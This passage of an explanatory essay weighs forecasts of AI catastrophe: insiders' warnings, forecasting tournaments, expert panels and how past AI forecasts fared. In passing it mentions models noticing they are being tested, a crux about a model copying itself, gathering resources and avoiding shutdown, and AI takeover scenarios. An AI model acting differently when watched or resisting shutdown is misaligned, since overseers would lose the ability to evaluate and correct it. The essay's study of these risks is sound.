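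Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites probability estimates from other well-known figures: 99.99 percent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10 to 20 percent from Hinton. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

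### How far to trust the insiders

Coxon is a good witness to what his colleagues say in private, since he worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hubinger and Marks supported his account. But Bensinger was also an insider in his field, and he overestimated how many of his colleagues shared his concern. Coxon could likewise be mistaking the views of the people he talks to for those of his colleagues in general.

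Working with unreleased models shows the worried employees how fast AI is improving and how well current oversight methods work. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), for example, Coxon described models noticing that they are being tested as "just a daily fact" of the work. But this year's unreleased models provide much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Hubinger's remark that there is no plan for aligning a superintelligence deserves more weight than his 10 percent estimate, since it is his job to know whether a plan exists.

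Outsiders mostly can't check these warnings, which Axios called "impossible to validate or appraise". Insiders have been wrong before. Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

Critics suspect a financial motive behind such warnings, since talk of world-ending power could make a company look more valuable or bring in regulation that protects the largest firms from competition. Huamani (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. Coxon himself fits this theory poorly because he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, although he still owns shares in OpenAI.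 Companies courting investors also have reasons to sound reassuring, and Coxon claims that executives tone down their fears when they speak to the press. Financial motives could therefore bias public statements in either direction.

Selection by belief is a bigger problem than money because it affects even sincere people. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and presented their company as the more safety-minded one, which would attract people who already feared AI. Hubinger and Marks hold jobs that few people would want unless they thought the danger was real. Marks's point about seniority has two possible explanations. Senior staff may be more worried because they know more, or because many of them joined early, when concern about safety was one of the main reasons to join.

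Selection can also make estimates too low, and Kestin and Soares suggest that it may do so among AI researchers in general. People who expect a technology to kill everyone will often decide not to help build it. The 5 percent median from the AI Impacts surveys is therefore not a neutral baseline for measuring the specialists' bias.

A company could learn a lot by asking new employees for their estimates before they see any internal models, and again a year later. If their estimates rose, the beliefs they arrived with could not explain the change. Without such data, the most informative testimony comes from people who have changed their minds. Paul Christiano, who was writing about AI safety with Amodei in 2016, said in September 2026 that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers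 reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. His long-standing interest in the subject can't explain this change in his view, though "meaningful" could mean 2 percent or 40 percent.

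## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

Most people who answer a survey about extinction spend a few minutes on the question and gain nothing from being right. To address both problems, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and judge predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources.

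Eighty of the participants were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term questions such as who will win a foreign election. The other 89 were experts on the risks, including about thirty on AI. FRI wanted to see what would happen when the two groups argued, since experts in AI may be poor forecasters and good forecasters may know little about AI.

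### Prizes for persuading and for predicting other people's answers

The tournament had four stages, which FRI's research director described in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organizers combined the teams so that the two groups had to respond to each other's arguments. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote about five million words in total.

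To encourage persuasion, FRI paid cash prizes to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

Accuracy was harder to reward, because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades and nobody could receive a prize after human extinction. For questions about the years after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The closer these predictions were, the better the score. If the experts' typical answer was 3 percent, someone who had predicted 4 percent would score better than someone who had predicted 15 percent, whatever either of them believed about the risk.

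*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends measures such as reciprocal scoring because feedback on the accuracy of long-range forecasts comes slowly. The approach assumes that people who understand how others reason are also better at judging the risk. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they do for forecasts spanning decades.

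### What the two groups forecast

In the tournament, an AI catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives the median final forecasts.

| Outcome | Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
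| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Neither outcome includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. The experts' 3 percent estimate therefore covers a narrower outcome than the 5 percent estimate in the AI Impacts surveys, which also included disempowerment.

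Although the experts were more pessimistic about AI, both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004 percent by 2100. Forecasters have a long record of asteroid impacts to draw on but no comparable record for AI, so the two groups had much more room to disagree about AI.

The superforecasters considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100, but they thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

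Teams that gave low estimates mostly pointed to practical obstacles. They argued that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI would have little reason to spend effort hunting them down, and that people would fight back. Others replied that an AI would have many possible weapons, including engineered diseases, and might need to succeed only once.

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only a small part of the gap. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI existed by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor or transform the economy as much. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent, which was still six times as high. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because only some participants answered the follow-up.)

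Judging by these answers, the superforecasters probably did not expect AGI soon. If the risk is 1 percent given AGI by 2070 and 0.225 percent overall, the chance of AGI by 2070 can be at most 22.5 percent, although medians from different questions need not be consistent in the way one person's beliefs should be. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2200 higher, at 3 percent, compared with 7 percent for the experts.

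### Why so few people changed their minds

Between the first and last stages, the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6 to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. The gap more than halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger did not want to put much weight on this convergence, and thought that news about AI during those months might have caused it.

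Some exchanges between experts and superforecasters were unproductive. Karger recalled that some experts based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the results would come too late to embarrass them. They note that those most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between long-run and short-run forecasts has another possible explanation. If AI progress is exponential, the early years may look much like slow progress, so people with opposite views of 2100 could honestly agree about 2024.

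The format may also be partly to blame. Former participants commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* complained of slow replies, hasty notes and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous members. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

Recruitment could have biased the results in either direction. Forty-two percent of the experts, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meeting, so the experts may have been unusually worried about AI. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. But some of the most worried experts may have stayed away too, because they preferred to work on reducing the risks.

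The participants with the best reciprocal scores were less worried than the rest. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for all the AI experts. But this top fifth consisted of five people, so the result is weak evidence that better forecasters see less danger. The scoring may also favor low estimates. People often assume that others think as they do, so a very worried person would tend to overestimate the others' forecasts when most participants were not very worried. Superforecasters scored higher because they predicted one another well, and they are a small community whose members had spent years discussing forecasts.

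Results on short-term questions haven't settled which group deserves more trust. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no correlation between accuracy on 38 resolved questions and views on long-term risk.

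A survey of the public that FRI ran alongside the tournament gives a reason to distrust both groups' estimates. After respondents saw the odds of rare events, their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million. Some of that drop was an artifact, since several people seem to have picked the lowest number on whatever list they saw. FRI had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters when Karger described it in 2024. The effect on superforecasters would probably be smaller because they have more practice with probabilities, but it could still be large.

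### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

Some readers suspected that the tournament's participants had never properly understood one another. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, in which opponents worked together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues called this an adversarial collaboration and described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which FRI released in March 2024.

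The team recruited eleven skeptics from among the tournament participants who had argued well and put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. Nine were superforecasters. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the team expected them to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Because the team chose people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided forecasters are in general. The team could only learn whether the gap would close and what caused it.

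The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, people from opposite sides met in pairs on video calls and tried to summarize each other's views.

The skeptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could describe the opposing arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

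The study used an unusually strict definition of existential catastrophe. It counted only extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or less than $1 trillion in annual world output, for at least a million years. A comfortable but permanently powerless humanity would not qualify. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had come to see an AI takeover without such a catastrophe as more likely.

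#### Questions that might change their minds

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Most would have an answer by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much their answers would change those estimates on average, weighting each possible answer by its probability.

One of the best questions was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger said that a positive finding would raise the skeptics' estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent. But the skeptics gave such a finding only about a 1 percent chance, so the expected increase was less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A negative finding would reassure the concerned group,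 because it would mean years of progress without these capabilities appearing.

Learning the answer would shrink the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. No other crux was expected to narrow the gap by much more.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about whether researchers could align AI with human goals, although a year-long war between major powers would also have raised their estimates. Skeptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies and about real AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group gave much weight to near-term economic effects or to progress in many AI capabilities. People in both groups expected to change their minds if their peers did, perhaps because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest new evidence.

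#### Later dangers and different starting points

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median probability they gave to AI exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent among the concerned. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

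The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. The groups still disagreed greatly about this century. The median forecast that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1 percent among the skeptics and 32 percent in the concerned group. The thousand-year question was much broader, since it included AI halving the human population and a severe fall in human well-being, so the similar answers to it don't mean that the groups disagree only about timing. A constant annual risk that adds up to 30 percent over a thousand years would come to less than 3 percent by 2100.

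Rosenberg and colleagues traced some of this disagreement to general outlook. The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they wanted demonstrations. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and they started from the history of other species, many of which died out after more intelligent humans arrived. A similar pattern had appeared in the tournament, where people who saw more risk from AI also tended to see more from nuclear weapons and disease.

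The label "skeptic" can be misleading, because several skeptics considered a 1 percent risk very high. One thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of losing most of humanity was 1 percent or 25 percent.

### Faster AI research and its consequences

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study with FRI that tested a step in the singularity hypothesis. Eight people with experience in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. METR defined a tripling as a two-year period with as much progress as the six years from 2018 through 2023.

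The study measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

The experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration was 20 percent, and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. When participants assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5 percent. METR concluded that AI reaching this level would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. That is true of the medians, although it is odd that the experts thought such a large step in research ability would make so little difference.

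The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the effects on the world. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in one year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. The superforecasters doubted that faster AI research could overcome physical limits and human intervention so quickly.

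There were 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so one or two people could have changed a median substantially. METR called the results only suggestive and noted that the experts did not represent AI researchers in general. But as in the adversarial collaboration, the groups were much closer on how capable AI would become than on how it would affect the world.

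### A standing panel

In June 2025, FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to track how opinions change as AI improves, which a single tournament can't do. The panel asks mostly the same people for new forecasts about once a month and will run until 2028. It started with more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

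The first results appeared in November 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Forecasts were much the same across the four professions, which is some evidence against the idea that economists are more sceptical about AI than industry staff. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for leading AI companies, so the panel could easily miss a difference between those companies' staff and everyone else.

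#### A share of votes reported as a probability

One of the first questions described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. The moderate scenario falls between the two.

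The panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow. FRI reported these answers as probabilities, including a "23% chance" of the rapid scenario, although the panelists did not say how likely each scenario was.

Critics soon objected online that a share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who is certain both that progress will be moderate and that 23 percent of the panel will call it rapid should answer 23 percent, despite thinking rapid progress has no chance. Another panelist might see a 60 percent chance of a breakthrough so dramatic that everyone would call progress rapid, and otherwise expect no votes for that option. It isn't clear whether this panelist should answer 60 percent (the weighted average of the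 two cases) or 100 percent (the more likely result).

FRI chose the unusual wording so that it could compare predictions with the panel's actual vote in 2030 and reward accurate ones, whereas nobody can check a probability that depends on each person's idea of "rapid". If panelists answered with averages, the 23 percent is the chance that a randomly chosen panelist will pick the rapid scenario. That equals the chance of rapid progress only if everyone will agree about what happened.

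FRI accepted the criticism and had corrected the report and the announcement by early December 2025. Both now state that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The words "most closely" also fix a related problem, since there were only three options and someone who expected AI to stop improving altogether would still have to choose "slow".

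#### When AGI will arrive

The panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, included a better-worded question about the probability that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The question defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times the price of human labor.

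In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80 percent chance. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

The post's heading gives 2050 as the experts' date without the condition. But half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so someone with the median answers would not reach an even chance of AGI until the late 2050s. Even 2050 is much later than the dates that existential risk specialists (2033) and national security practitioners (2032) gave in the surveys from the same year, although the definitions differ.

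The panelists also came to expect a larger impact from AI. They rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who had also answered in the summer of 2025, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Some of the wave's short-term forecasts already seemed to underestimate the pace of progress before it closed. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability, and a model reached 3.1 hours during the survey.

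#### Catastrophes under slow and rapid progress

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's forecasts for two of the three scenarios.

| Deadline | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
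|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by five over the longer periods and by more than twelve before 2030. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed 800 million people.

Each of these forecasts assumes a scenario, so the dispute about votes does not affect them. But it does prevent anyone from combining them into a single estimate, which would require the probability of each scenario. If the risk under moderate progress lies between the risks under the other two scenarios, the overall figure for 2100 is between 2 and 10 percent. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a 12 percent chance of a disaster of the same size. The panel includes many economists and policy researchers,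 so its makeup may explain the difference better than any change of opinion since 2022.

The phrase "AI-related" is open to interpretation. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two thirds of the total risk of such catastrophes to AI. Experts who attributed a larger share to AI argued that it is becoming involved in every way a catastrophe could happen. Forecasters might therefore disagree about whether a nuclear war in which military AI gave bad advice is AI-related.

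Respondents thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters, and 35 percent among the public. Forecasters were mostly thinking of cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure.

#### Economic growth

The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered economic growth, where an intelligence explosion might be expected to show up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, under rapid progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050, compared with about 2 percent a year recently. At 5 percent, an economy doubles in about 14 years instead of 35. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten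 chance of growth of at least 10 percent.

Economists were slightly more conservative in a separate study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Their median forecast for annual US economic growth was 2.5 percent overall, and only 3.5 percent if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They cited slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks and the history of earlier technologies as reasons to expect growth to stay near its recent trend. The study's experts disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

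## How past forecasts about AI have fared

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to check how earlier forecasts about AI had turned out, using a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median of a survey.

The predicted dates varied so widely, often by fifty years even among experts, that most had to be wrong. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 34 percent of the 62 expert predictions and 39 percent of the 33 non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not improve predictions of when AI would arrive. They also tested a popular theory that experts predict AI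 will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries. An AI researcher who offered an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and Good, Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

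When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by profession, 54 percent of those from AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent of those from other AI researchers and 13 percent of those from people who were neither researchers nor futurists. We can't tell from these percentages which group predicts better.

The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed by then, which excludes most long-range ones. And someone who always says "twenty years" will eventually be right. AI Impacts has a milder view than Armstrong and Sotala. It thinks predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative, and that they tend to be too early, partly because optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

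Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts tend to judge well when they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. These conditions hold for predicting next year's AI models but not for predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

### Forecasts that have come due

Many recent forecasts about AI are precise enough to score. The widest set comes from an AI Digest survey in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results. The panel's programming forecast is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*.

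| Question | Forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, exam and reading tests (MATH, MMLU, QuALITY) | Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Slower gains | Faster gains | Too slow |
| Theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | About 2045 | By 2026 | Too slow |
| Hard programming problems (LiveCodeBench Pro) | Expert panel, late 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey | Too slow |
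| Length of software task done with 80% reliability | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours during the survey | Probably too slow |
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench, where 1 is expert level) | AI Digest, for 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| Extremely hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | AI Digest, for 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | AI Digest, for 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
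| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | AI Digest, for 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | AI Digest, for 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | AI Digest, for 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | AI Digest, for 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

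Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. But one advance in training methods can raise scores on many tests at once, so seven underestimates are much weaker evidence than seven independent ones would be.

The AI Digest's forecasters did best, and they were an unusual group. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. People who expected fast progress would be likely to do well in a year of fast progress, but within this group, those who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

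Even this group's forecast of the AI companies' revenue was barely half the actual figure. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, still far below actual revenue. The group also overestimated public concern about AI. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench too, partly because they reasoned that scores on a popular test usually climb quickly to the maximum.

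The programming result is less dramatic than it looks because the test had only 15 hard problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post. The four leading models had each solved one before OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, which was enough to reach the experts' forecast for 2030.

Some of the AI Digest questions asked for probabilities, which are usually scored with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65 percent for the risk from models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the forecasts scored 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average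 of 0.26. Someone who answered 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to show that these people are bad forecasters, but they did better on the questions about benchmarks than on those about AI's consequences.

Earlier forecasters made bigger mistakes in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. Armstrong and Sotala cite Alan Turing's estimate that machines would pass his test 30 percent of the time by 2000, and a 2011 prediction that AIs would be replacing scientists within a decade.

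### The Millennium Prize problems

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress by "grind", which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight. As an example of the second, they gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. They wrote that nobody knew how to estimate when someone would prove it, though its age was some evidence that a proof wasn't close.

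The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, estimated how likely AI was to solve one of them, or substantially help solve one, by given years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median probabilities of 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the experts gave at least an even chance by 2030.

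AI solved two of the six open Millennium Prize problems within fifteen months. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI had set its model to work on all six, and the researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent programs had checked it.

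The second proof still surprised forecasters. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters had given a 10 percent chance that any additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as writing that, only a week earlier, forecasters had expected the proof in 2035.

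Many of the panelists who gave low probabilities in 2025 had argued that these problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs that current AI could not make. They were wrong about what AI could do. They also tended to ignore or dismiss a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and some mathematicians were twelve to eighteen months away from solving one of the problems, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes. A rival company solved it after twenty months, so his prediction was closer than the median expert's.

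Other panelists pointed out, correctly, that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute will not pay for the Riemann proof until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it. One panelist also noted that AI's contribution had to be something people probably couldn't have produced without it, and Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis written without AI. If the organizers apply such conditions strictly, the official score could favor forecasters who understood the conditions but misjudged what AI could do in mathematics.

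A 10 percent forecast isn't refuted when the event happens, because events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. If the event happens, someone who said 10 percent gets a Brier score of 0.81 and someone who said 50 percent gets 0.25, where lower is better. That is some evidence for the second person's view of AI, but strong evidence would require similar results on several such questions.

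### From benchmarks to extinction

People who underestimate AI's abilities do not necessarily underestimate the chance that it will kill everyone. That chance depends on how soon very capable AI arrives and on what happens then, and benchmarks test only forecasts of how soon it arrives. The persuasion tournament's superforecasters estimated a far lower risk of extinction than the AI experts did even when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, so a mistake about timing can't account for most of their disagreement.

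Yudkowsky and Williams could agree completely on how badly the forecasters did and still disagree about what the Riemann proof implies. Yudkowsky called the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", a warning sign that people had named in advance, and argued that the methods behind the proof should work for anything one can definitely test, including improvements to AI. Williams considers that possible, but suggests that the kind of intelligence needed may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

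Accuracy on short-term questions might still help identify whose long-term forecasts deserve trust. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, although they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. But the questions covered periods from hours to years, whereas most extinction forecasts run to 2100. In the two groups studied so far, the AI Digest's forecasters and the tournament's participants, short-term accuracy had little or no relation to views about the longer term.

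Forecasters should still take a poor record into account. If AI keeps progressing faster than they expect, they have probably misunderstood what drives progress, and should at least move their predicted dates for AGI earlier.

### Can the probabilities guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no track record can show that estimates of extinction risk from AI are reliable. They accept forecasting as an academic activity but object when governments use the estimates to justify costly restrictions. They think a government should be able to explain its reasons to people who disagree, and that nobody can explain where these estimates come from.

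There are no past cases of extinction from AI to count, so people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents instead. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can help forecasters estimate a risk when there are no past cases to learn from. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and can calculate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests. No comparable model exists for AI, where the unknowns are future technology and how people will govern it.

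Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scores can't settle who is right, because exaggerating small risks barely changes a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, by less than one percentage point. Squaring that difference and averaging over all the questions gives a gap in Brier scores of less than one millionth. Each forecaster would have to make around a trillion forecasts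 before that gap could be distinguished from luck.

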